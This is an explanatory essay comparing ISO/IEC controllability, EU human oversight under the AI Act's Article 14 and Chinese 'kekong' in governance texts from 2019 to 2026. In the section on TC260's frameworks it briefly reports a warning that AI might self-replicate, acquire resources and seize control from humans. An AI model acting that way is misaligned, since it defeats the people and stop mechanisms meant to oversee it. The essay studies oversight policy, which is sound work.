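# Human control in Western AI frameworks compared with Chinese controllability

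## What do control, oversight and accountability mean for an AI system?

Since 2019, governments, expert groups and international organisations have published lists of the qualities an AI system should have before people rely on it. The OECD, a forum of 38 countries, defines an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The lists share many qualities, such as fairness and privacy, but differ on where human power over the system belongs. Chinese governance documents include controllability among the qualities AI must have, while the EU's texts ask for human oversight. The OECD covers the subject partly under human rights and partly under safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes neither control nor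 oversight among its seven characteristics.

Comparing human control in Western frameworks with Chinese controllability requires distinguishing control, oversight and accountability, which people blur in ordinary speech. Controllability is a property that engineers build into a system or leave out. Oversight is an activity that people carry out well, badly or not at all. Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to answer for what happened.

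### Controllability

The most exact definition of controllability comes from engineering. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary published jointly by two international standards bodies, defines it as the property "which allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller is an authorised human or another agent outside the system. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification on this property, uses the same definition.

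A system must meet two conditions to count as controllable. It must represent its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable behaviour, well enough for the controller to act on. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A delivery robot that shows its position and speed on a screen and halts on command would meet both conditions. If its radio failed, it would no longer meet the second, even with the screen still working. ISO/IEC call this an "out of control state", meaning an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot carry them out. Broken communications, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem can cause it.

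ISO/IEC deliberately leave open who or what does the controlling, so anyone who wants human control has to require it separately. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. A program that cuts a robot's power whenever the robot strays outside a fence would therefore make it controllable, even with nobody present.

Controllability also comes in degrees. The 2024 specification describes a range from no external control to direct control. It also accounts for the time and energy a handover takes and the uncertainty both sides can face during it. ISO/IEC (2023) included timing in its quality model for AI systems, where "intervenability" means the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. A stop command that takes effect only after a collision would score badly on intervenability, even though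 it stops the system.

Autonomy is the opposite of all this. The 2022 vocabulary calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints is "heteronomous". By that standard, a driverless taxi that obeys a remote operator is not autonomous, even if its maker describes it that way.

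Controllability is a Western term as well as a Chinese one. It appears in the trustworthiness chapter of the 2022 vocabulary, which CEN, the European standards committee, approved without modification as a European standard in June 2023. The standards bodies of 34 countries had until that December to give it national status. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is the identical British edition. European policy documents still do not give controllability a heading, and that omission needs explaining.

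"Controllability" also has other, sometimes confusing, meanings. In ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, it depends on how quickly the driver reacts, so it is partly a property of the driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, want to widen that definition because a driverless lorry has no driver to react. Writers on "human-centred AI", a school of design that starts from people's needs, use the term much more broadly. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), "human controllability" includes override buttons, trained operators, regulators and audit trails. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly observes that people in the field mostly tie controllability to human agency and oversight. This broad sense doesn't distinguish between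 the machine, the operator and the regulator, so the narrow engineering sense is better for a comparison.

### Human oversight and human agency

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can override or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy rules within the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight more fully, as requiring at least one human operator to actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions, and be able to intervene. Some oversight can take place before a system goes into use, but the EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential because an operator can still catch an output before it takes effect.

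Human oversight depends on controllability because it includes the ability to intervene. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". A person cannot override a system that has no means of accepting an override. However, even excellent controls do not provide oversight unless someone uses them.

Human agency, as distinct from oversight, is a person's ability to make their own informed decisions when AI is involved. That person is usually a user or someone the system affects. A patient who understands that software suggested her treatment, and who can refuse it, has agency, while the hospital technician who watches the software for faults is doing oversight. The EU's expert group put both under one heading. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the reasoning in the group's guidelines that AI should support people's autonomy and decision-making, and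 must therefore support the user's agency and allow for human oversight. Some authors, as EDPS notes, use "agency" for an operator's authority to overrule a machine, which blurs the distinction.

### Accountability, and how the ideas come apart

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for an AI system and bear the consequences. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2022) collected 230 AI terms in a glossary that gives several definitions of accountability. A separate entry, taken from a draft of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, defines "accountable" as "answerable for actions, decisions, and performance". A note to one of the definitions of accountability adds that someone must be accountable *to* somebody, by particular means and according to particular criteria. The law sometimes requires accountability, as when EU data protection rules oblige an organisation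 to report a breach, but it can also be an ethical standard with no legal consequences. Liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm, is the part of accountability that a court can enforce.

The EU and the United States agreed on a joint definition of accountability in May 2023, which NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, cites in its *Glossary of Terms*. In governance, accountability is defined as an obligation to account for one's activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results openly. The definition does not require that the accountable party could have prevented the result.

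Three cases show how control, oversight and accountability can exist separately. In the first, which is invented, a water company lets an AI system set the pressure in its pipes. The control room has a live display and a stop switch, and engineers have tested both. The company then abolishes the night shift to save money. At three one morning, the system raises the pressure too far and a main bursts. The stop switch works, but nobody is there to press it. The system is controllable throughout, but nobody oversees it at night once the shift is gone.

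In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades based on each school's past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately harmed. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, it met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual itself could still drop the algorithm, but the people appointed to monitor it could not stop it, so they hardly counted as overseers under the EDPS definition.

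A firm can be accountable for a system it does not control. Suppose a maker of delivery drones is subject to strict liability, a legal rule under which a firm pays for damage whether or not it was at fault. A flaw in a supplier's chip, which no test of the day could have revealed, cuts the radio link in mid-flight. An operator watches on a map as the drone crashes through the roof of a greenhouse. The firm is fully accountable and pays for the damage, although it could neither foresee the failure nor stop the drone.

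The EDPS warns against adding human oversight to a decision process as a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. For example, a clerk who must approve four hundred automated refusals a day has little control over them, even though the clerk's name is on each one.

### The documents, and which of them bind

This comparison draws on six documents. The two Chinese ones come from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. The committee issued eight principles in June 2019, which appear in English in *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) from DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University. It followed them with ethical norms in September 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence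 Released* (2021), that the norms specify no method of enforcement and no punishment. However, they apply to every person or company that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted*.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). According to AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service, the Commission then "encouraged stakeholders" to implement the group's seven requirements. The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, those in categories that the Act specifies. These requirements fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under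 its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | China's AI governance expert committee | June 2019 | Voluntary | All parties related to AI development |
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | The same committee | September 2021 | No enforcement or penalties in the text | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI |
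| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | April 2019 | Voluntary | Stakeholders in general |
| AI Act | European Union | 2024, amended 2026 | Binding law | For high-risk systems, mainly providers and deployers |
| Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD Council | May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Not legally binding; a political commitment | Adhering governments and all "AI actors" |
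| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations in every sector |

Of the six texts, only the AI Act is legally binding. The European Commission's *Article 14*, its provision on human oversight, uses "shall" to require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The other five texts use "should" or offer advice. The OECD's carries the most weight among them, because governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation make a political commitment, and other adherents expect them to do their best to follow it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, offers guidance on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and a revised edition is in progress. NIST's *Glossary* describes the framework as suitable for any organisation in any sector, so the framework cannot be very specific about any one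 of them.

A voluntary list of values can name "controllability" without elaborating, because nobody will ever have to prove compliance with it. A law has to describe what a company must do, so its text is longer and includes conditions. Neither the AI Act's longer text on control nor a bold single word in a Chinese list is therefore proof that one side cares more about control. Although the AI Act is binding, its duties start to apply in stages.

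The fairest comparison is between the three 2019 texts. The EU's expert group, the OECD Council and the Chinese committee all published between 8 April and 17 June, and none of their texts had the force of law. Comparing the Chinese principles with the AI Act is much rougher, and it would be unfair to China to treat the 2019 and 2021 texts as the whole of its rules. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that China released a final trial version of a regulation on AI ethics reviews in April 2026. Under the earlier draft, reviewers would have re-examined approved projects at least once a year, or at least every six months if the projects needed a second review by experts.

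Drafters may name control by itself or place it under another heading, and this choice might affect what people do. A separate heading might lead engineers to build a stop switch and auditors to test it, while a line under "accountability" might lead a firm to buy insurance. The heading might also make no practical difference. Under "safety", the OECD asks for ways to override and decommission harmful systems, and under "safe", NIST mentions the ability to shut systems down, so a reader who searched only the headings for the word "control" would miss both. Comparing what each text would require the builder and the user of the same AI system to do would show whether the heading matters.

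## What do Chinese documents mean by "controllable" AI?

The Chinese word for "controllable" is *kekong* (可控), which joins the characters for "can" and "control". Like the English adjective, it leaves open who does the controlling. Its opposite is *shikong* (失控), "out of control". Since 2017, Chinese drafters have used *kekong* in many AI documents, but under it they have sometimes listed qualities of a machine and sometimes rights of its users. Recent texts add precautions against an AI system that nobody can stop.

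Chinese writers on AI have mostly worked without an official definition of "controllable". In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of "loss of control" for AI in the Chinese literature. Its researchers therefore started from the ordinary word for control, which means steering or mastering a thing so that it stays within bounds. Control in this sense requires an accurate assessment of the thing and a way to correct its course. This is close to ISO/IEC's two conditions, that the controller can see the system's state and that the system carries out instructions.

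CISS also distinguishes two senses of losing control. The thing being controlled may stop working according to set rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. If a warehouse robot starts stacking crates in front of a fire exit, it is out of control in the first sense, even if the staff can still switch it off. If hackers lock the staff out of the console while the robot goes on stacking correctly, it is out of control only in the second sense. Chinese documents use the same vocabulary for both.

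### The 2019 principles: a quality of the system

In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way. The national expert committee on AI governance repeated the three adjectives in the preamble to its eight principles of June 2019. It used two of them as the heading of principle V, which DigiChina translates as "Secure/safe and controllable".

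In principle V, controllability is a property of AI systems. The systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness. The committee also wanted AI to be robust and hard to tamper with, and wanted developers and others to become able to assess its security. The principle does not mention an operator or a stop switch. "Supervisability" comes nearest because it presupposes a supervisor, but it is still a property of the system. An engineer could use principle V as the start of a specification, but it gives managers no guidance on how many people to put on a shift.

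The verbs also require only improvement, so a system that is barely controllable today satisfies the principle if the next version is slightly better. The committee set no minimum level of controllability for putting a system on the market.

Principle VI covers responsibility separately and calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear what developers, users and beneficiaries are each responsible for. The committee put the individual's "right to know and right to choose" under privacy, in principle IV. Based on the 2019 text alone, it is fair to say that China treats control as a property of the machine.

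### The 2021 norms: a power that people keep

Two years later, the same committee described controllability very differently. Its Ethical Norms of September 2021 set six basic requirements for all AI activities and 18 more specific ones for management, research, supply and use. The fourth basic requirement, Article 3(IV), is the "assurance of controllability and trustworthiness" in CSET's translation. People must have "fully autonomous decision-making rights" under this article. They may accept or reject an AI service, and may at any time withdraw from an interaction with AI or terminate an AI system's operation. The clause ends with a general demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control."

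The subject of this clause is "humans". Of the eight system qualities in principle V, only controllability and trustworthiness appear, both in the heading. Most of the clause is about human agency, such as a patient's ability to refuse a treatment that software suggested. The power to terminate a system falls under human oversight. By 2021, then, a Chinese state committee had put much of the European content under the Chinese heading of controllability. The popular contrast, in which China asks for controllable machines and Europe asks for people to exercise control, is therefore too simple.

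Article 3(IV) gives all these rights to "humans" in general and does not say who holds which. If a bank answers its telephones with an AI system, a customer should be able to refuse to speak to it or hang up halfway through, but presumably the bank, not the customer, should decide whether to shut it down for everyone. The right to withdraw also does little for people who never interact with the system, such as a loan applicant whose application is scored by the bank's software in the background.

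CSET translates the heading of the next provision, Article 3(V), as the "strengthening of accountability", but the Chinese wording, 强化责任担当 in the reprint *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), is closer to "strengthening the willingness to shoulder responsibility". "Accountability" suggests that someone else demands an explanation, whereas *dandang* (担当) suggests that a person takes on a burden voluntarily. The article includes both ideas, calling for "self-reflection and self-discipline" as well as accountability mechanisms, and telling people not to avoid investigations.

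It also makes humans "the ultimately responsible entities". This fits the preceding clause, because holding people responsible for a machine seems fairer if they could have stopped it. However, the committee did not make responsibility depend on control, so humans are still ultimately responsible if the stop button fails, much as a firm under strict liability is responsible for harm even when it was not at fault.

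### From the 2023 initiative to the safety frameworks

In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which states China's position for an international audience. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, gives the initiative's key phrase on risk, a call to continually improve the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology. All four are qualities of the technology, as in 2019.

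Chinese diplomats used the term in a sense closer to human control that same year. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI. MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so its selection leans towards such statements.

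TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, was given the job of turning the initiative into something more practical. It published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). None of the framework's four principles concerns loss of control, which appears as the last item under "ethical risks". There, TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans".

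The last risk on the list was alarming, but the countermeasures hardly addressed it. For ethical risks, TC260 proposed filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, plus emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. An emergency control might stop a runaway system, but TC260 didn't explain how it should work against software that resisted it. Elsewhere in version 1.0, "loss of control" means a more ordinary failure caused by improper use or an outside attack, and is listed alongside hallucinations and declining performance.

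Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that TC260 added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. The new version also has an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the appendix puts human control first and calls for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control".

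A circuit breaker can cut a system off automatically when a reading passes a limit, whereas one-click control works only if a person notices the problem and clicks. The appendix calls for humans to have the final say, which circuit breakers alone cannot ensure. It also limits this demand to "critical stages", which someone, probably the developer, has to identify.

Some commentary overstates the change. Version 1.0 already had nearly the same warning about self-aware AI that Jiang presents as a striking part of version 2.0. TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence "beyond expectation" and much more about what to do. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, lists kill switches among the technical measures. It also mentions version rollback, which lets developers return to an earlier model, and counts more than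 30 measures across the life cycle. SESEC, in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), adds that TC260 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and at what scale.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" because its core objective had become keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote this on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that guides the project, so it is closer to an official explanation than an outside assessment. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, counting nearly thirty risks in the document and treating it as an open question which of them the Communist Party prioritizes. China's binding AI rules have so far mostly served to control political content.

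The current edition is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle on preventing loss of control | None | Added | Kept, as the last of five |
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative (wider effects on society) | The same three |
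| Safety guidelines organised by | Type of actor, such as developer or user | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |
| Appendix on trustworthy AI | None | Added, with human control first | Kept |

In version 3.0, TC260 included an appendix with a risk management framework for AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves to pursue a goal. It fills about fourteen pages of the English text, compared with about three for the appendix on trustworthy AI.

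In the preface, TC260 also describes AI as already showing signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and asks whether the technology's pace and direction will outrun human foresight and control. In 2019 the committee wanted controllable systems, but by 2026 TC260 was also worried about control over the course of AI development, which a stop button on a single product cannot provide. Xi raised both concerns at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where MIRI quotes him calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI to be "always under human control". At least in English, the last phrase matches Article 3(IV) of the 2021 norms.

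Control is not the overriding aim, however. Version 3.0 gives development and *anquan* equal weight, but it calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority. The word "controllable" is also used somewhat habitually. For example, one of the chapters on governance proposes a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms can try out products. There the word describes the regulator's experiment and has little to do with AI escaping human control.

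### Safe, secure, or both?

*Kekong* usually appears with *anquan* (安全). The official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) repeats the guiding principle of version 3.0, which includes the phrase *anquan kekong*. *Anquan* covers both safety, which is protection from accidents and harm, and security, which is protection from attackers and other threats. English has separate words for these, and DigiChina's translators used both, writing "safe/secure".

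TC260's own English translations use both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. The word is "Safety" in the framework's name on the title page of version 3.0, but *wangluo anquan* (网络安全, literally "network *anquan*") becomes "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Version 1.0 refers to "AI safety" but also to "equal emphasis on development and security", and one of its headings reads "Safety and security risks". A single Chinese word can cover both meanings, but an English reader might think that the drafters were moving between two subjects.

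The difference matters for control because safety and security can conflict. Letting anybody in a factory press the emergency button makes the factory safer, but a security engineer would want to restrict a stop command sent over the internet to authorised staff, so that strangers couldn't use it. A developer who reads *anquan kekong* as "safe and controllable" might therefore build a different stop mechanism from one who reads it as "secure and controllable". Chinese authorities have also made "secure and controllable" a condition for buying technology, mainly out of concern about who supplies it.

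The other term that regularly appears with *kekong* is *kexin* (可信), which means "trustworthy". It appears next to control in the 2021 norms, the framework and the ethics review rules. Western frameworks usually treat trustworthiness as the overall goal and list the characteristics that contribute to it. The Chinese phrase *kekong kexin*, "controllable and trustworthy", puts the two side by side, and the texts don't specify whether a system is trustworthy because people can control it or has to earn trust in some other way.

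### What a developer has to do

Most of these documents only make recommendations. The 2021 norms have no enforcement mechanism, and Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 of the framework as non-binding. TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications, which it released in Nanning on 19 May 2026, are also only recommendations. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, quote TC260's description of the guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

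The guidelines are nevertheless good evidence of what Chinese drafters now mean by control. One of their principles is "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness", and they call for "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. This is a Chinese version of human oversight. The guidelines also urge users to use AI in moderation and not to let it replace real relationships, which goes further into private life than a European reader might expect.

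The main text with legal force is a set of measures on AI ethics review. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft in August 2025, and the ministry and nine other bodies adopted the final version, still labelled "trial", on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They published it in early April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline" in English. That term understates their legal force, because the articles state what organisations "shall" do, as translated in Geopolitechs's *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

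The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. A university or company doing such work must set up an ethics committee, and the project leader must apply to it for review. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee can't do the review, an outside service centre does it. At least five members attend a full review meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. The committee must then keep re-examining approved projects, as the draft also required, and may suspend or end them.

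Under Article 15(3), the reviewers have to consider three things for controllability and trustworthiness:

- whether the system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation
- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies

This is the clearest account of *kekong* ("controllable") in any of the Chinese texts. It treats controllability as a quality of the machine, a power of the user and a task for the organisation. Article 15(5) covers accountability separately, including whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened.

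For a delivery robot, the review would cover whether it copes with snow, whether its user can stop or redirect it, and whether the company has a plan in case it rolls onto a motorway. The review would not cover how quickly the robot must stop, because Article 15(3) sets no time limit or test. "Users" is also vague, since it could mean the courier firm that runs the robot or the customer waiting for a parcel.

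The final measures are somewhat softer than the 2025 draft. The draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required developers to be able to take timely remedial measures in an emergency and to have "operationally feasible" emergency plans. The final criteria cover only whether they have made plans. A company with detailed written plans but no working stop command might therefore do better under the final wording, although it should still fail on users' ability to intervene. The drafters also dropped "strengthening accountability" from the general principles in Article 3 but kept "controllable and trustworthy". The omission probably matters less than it seems, since Article 15 still includes logs and traceability.

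The authorities organise a second review by outside experts for some projects. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), these projects include highly autonomous decision-making systems in safety-critical settings. The authorities may waive this second review if the system already goes through another approval process that checks its ethics, such as algorithm registration.

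Enforcement is the weak point. SESEC notes that the measures contain no penalties of their own, so regulators must rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The first review also takes place inside the organisation that wants to build the system. The organisation must ensure that the committee can work independently, but the members may well be colleagues of the people whose project they are judging. It is too early to know how strict the committees will be. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry would first try out the review system in selected provincial-level regions.

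Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would do with NIST's, and it has already done so for the labelling of AI-generated content. Those labels don't help anyone stop an AI system, however. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard with basic *anquan* requirements for applications of AI agents. It also quotes a government spokesman promising faster work on a general AI Law. The standard is more likely than the law to contain a testable rule on stopping an AI system, but so far it is only planned.

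## What does the EU require under human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, headed "Human oversight", contains a binding rule on stopping an AI system, although companies don't have to comply with it until December 2027. Several of the ideas behind the rule come from guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The legislators kept the group's wording on a stop button almost unchanged, but they moved most of what it had written about people's own choices to other parts of the Act, or left it out.

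### The 2019 guidelines

The expert group listed seven requirements, which it considered equally important, in this order: "human agency and oversight," robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The group separated the power to intervene in a system from the duty to answer for it, which falls under accountability. Accountability covers audits, reports of harm, and redress for the people a system has harmed.

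The group based the first requirement on the ethical principle of respect for human autonomy, which holds that people who deal with AI should keep the power to run their own lives and that AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. The group concluded that people should have meaningful choices when they work with AI, and that this requires human oversight of the systems. The guidelines probably have no heading for controllability, which is a quality of the machine, because the drafters began with a person's freedom and so named what the person does.

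The requirement's three parts are fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. "Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for the human rights in its treaties and charter. If a system might endanger these rights, its developers should assess the likely effects before they build it, and ask whether they can reduce the harm or justify it in a democratic society.

Under human agency, the group wanted people to understand a system well enough to challenge it where possible. It worried about software that influences people in ways they can't easily notice, for example through manipulation or conditioning. It also stressed people's existing right under EU data protection law to be protected from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

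Human oversight is meant to keep an AI system from undermining people's autonomy or causing other harm. The European Commission's summary of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI still lists the expert group's three modes of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

- A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A radiologist would confirm each finding before it went into the patient's file.
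- A human on the loop can intervene while engineers design the system, and then monitors how it works. A radiologist might help to set the threshold for reporting a fracture and later keep an eye on the error rate.
- A human in command oversees everything the system does, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. The hospital's medical director might allow the software for wrists but not for spines, or decide against buying it.

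The group did not recommend one mode of oversight for every system. It thought that in many cases a human in the loop was neither possible nor desirable. A bank's fraud filter, for example, may check thousands of card payments a minute, too many for a clerk to approve one by one. The group therefore proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, repeats this principle in its guide to Article 14, so at least one regulator still uses the guidelines to interpret the law.

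The group's definition of human-on-the-loop is weaker than the usual one. Engineers normally use the phrase for a person who supervises a running system and can step in. The group mentions intervention only during the design cycle, and only monitoring while the system is running. Read literally, this would include a radiologist who can see the software going wrong but can't switch it off. AESIA's English text improves on this by extending intervention to the whole life cycle, but it also calls this mode "human control", although the other two modes are forms of human control too.

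Some human control also appears under safety rather than oversight. In its requirement on technical robustness, the group asked for fallback plans, such as having the system ask for a human operator before it continues.

### The self-assessment list

The guidelines included a trial version of a checklist. The Commission piloted it with organisations in the second half of 2019, and the feedback included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Organisations fill it in themselves, and the group did not guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements.

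Six of the main questions are about human agency. The organisation considers, for example, whether people might mistake the system for a human, whether users might rely on it too much, and whether it might manipulate them or make them addicted. A company that sells a companion chatbot would have to think about users who become too attached to it. A stop button would do little to help these users, because they are very unlikely to press it.

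Another five questions are about oversight. The organisation identifies which of the three modes it uses and whether the system is autonomous or learns by itself. Such a system may need special measures. The organisation also checks whether the overseers have had specific training, whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether a "stop button" or another procedure can safely abort an operation.

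The question about the stop button is about the machine, since an overseer can only press a button that has been built into it. By 2020, the EU's experts had therefore put a controllability requirement under the heading of oversight. They set no standard for the answer, so a company could truthfully answer yes even if nobody had ever tried the button while the system was busy.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

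The guidelines covered AI in general, while Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The companion chatbot would normally fall outside Article 14.

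Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty is to make oversight possible, so a provider could fulfil it even if none of its customers assigned anyone to oversee the system. A token display is not enough, because the oversight must be effective. For example, people can oversee little with a console that shows forty alarms at once in the same red.

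Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is especially meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore mostly a final safeguard, and a provider shouldn't sell a badly tested system and expect the customer's staff to catch the errors. This aim is narrower than that of the expert group, which wanted oversight partly for the sake of human autonomy itself.

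AESIA illustrates the danger with a smart insulin pump. If a physical fault in the device leads to a wrong blood reading, the software may propose the wrong dose. The patient may then take that dose if no doctor checks it. AESIA also argues that people at the provider and the deployer must be able to monitor the system because they bear the final responsibility for what it does.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of the pump could build in an alarm for impossible readings and tell clinics to review the dosing log every week. This flexibility is a weak point. An instruction in a manual costs much less than a redesign, so a provider has an incentive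 to find that a built-in safeguard is not technically feasible.

Paragraph 4, which contains most of the detail, requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented, but they are based on AESIA's pump.

| Provision | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
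| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice anomalies | Know that the sensor can fail, and spot an impossible reading |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Question a strange dose even though the last hundred were right |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell a proposed dose from one the patient has already received |
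| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the proposed dose and choose another |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Stop the automatic dosing without cutting off all insulin |

AESIA sorts these abilities into two groups. Points (a) and (c) are about understanding the system, while (b), (d) and (e) are about the overseers' autonomy in relation to it.

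The verbs in point (d) refer to different powers. Overseers disregard an output by not acting on it and override it by replacing it with their own decision. Reversing an output means undoing it later, which works for a rejected loan application but not for insulin already in the patient's body. For the pump, the power to override is much more useful than the power to reverse, but only if the doctor can use it in time.

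The words "safe state" in point (e) matter as much as the stop button. A patient with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin, so a pump that stops may be more dangerous than one that keeps running with a small error. Its safe state might be a fixed background dose. The provider has to work this out in advance, because the person who presses the button in an emergency won't have time to. Article 14 sets no time limit for reaching the safe state, and China's ethics review measures set none for users' power to intervene.

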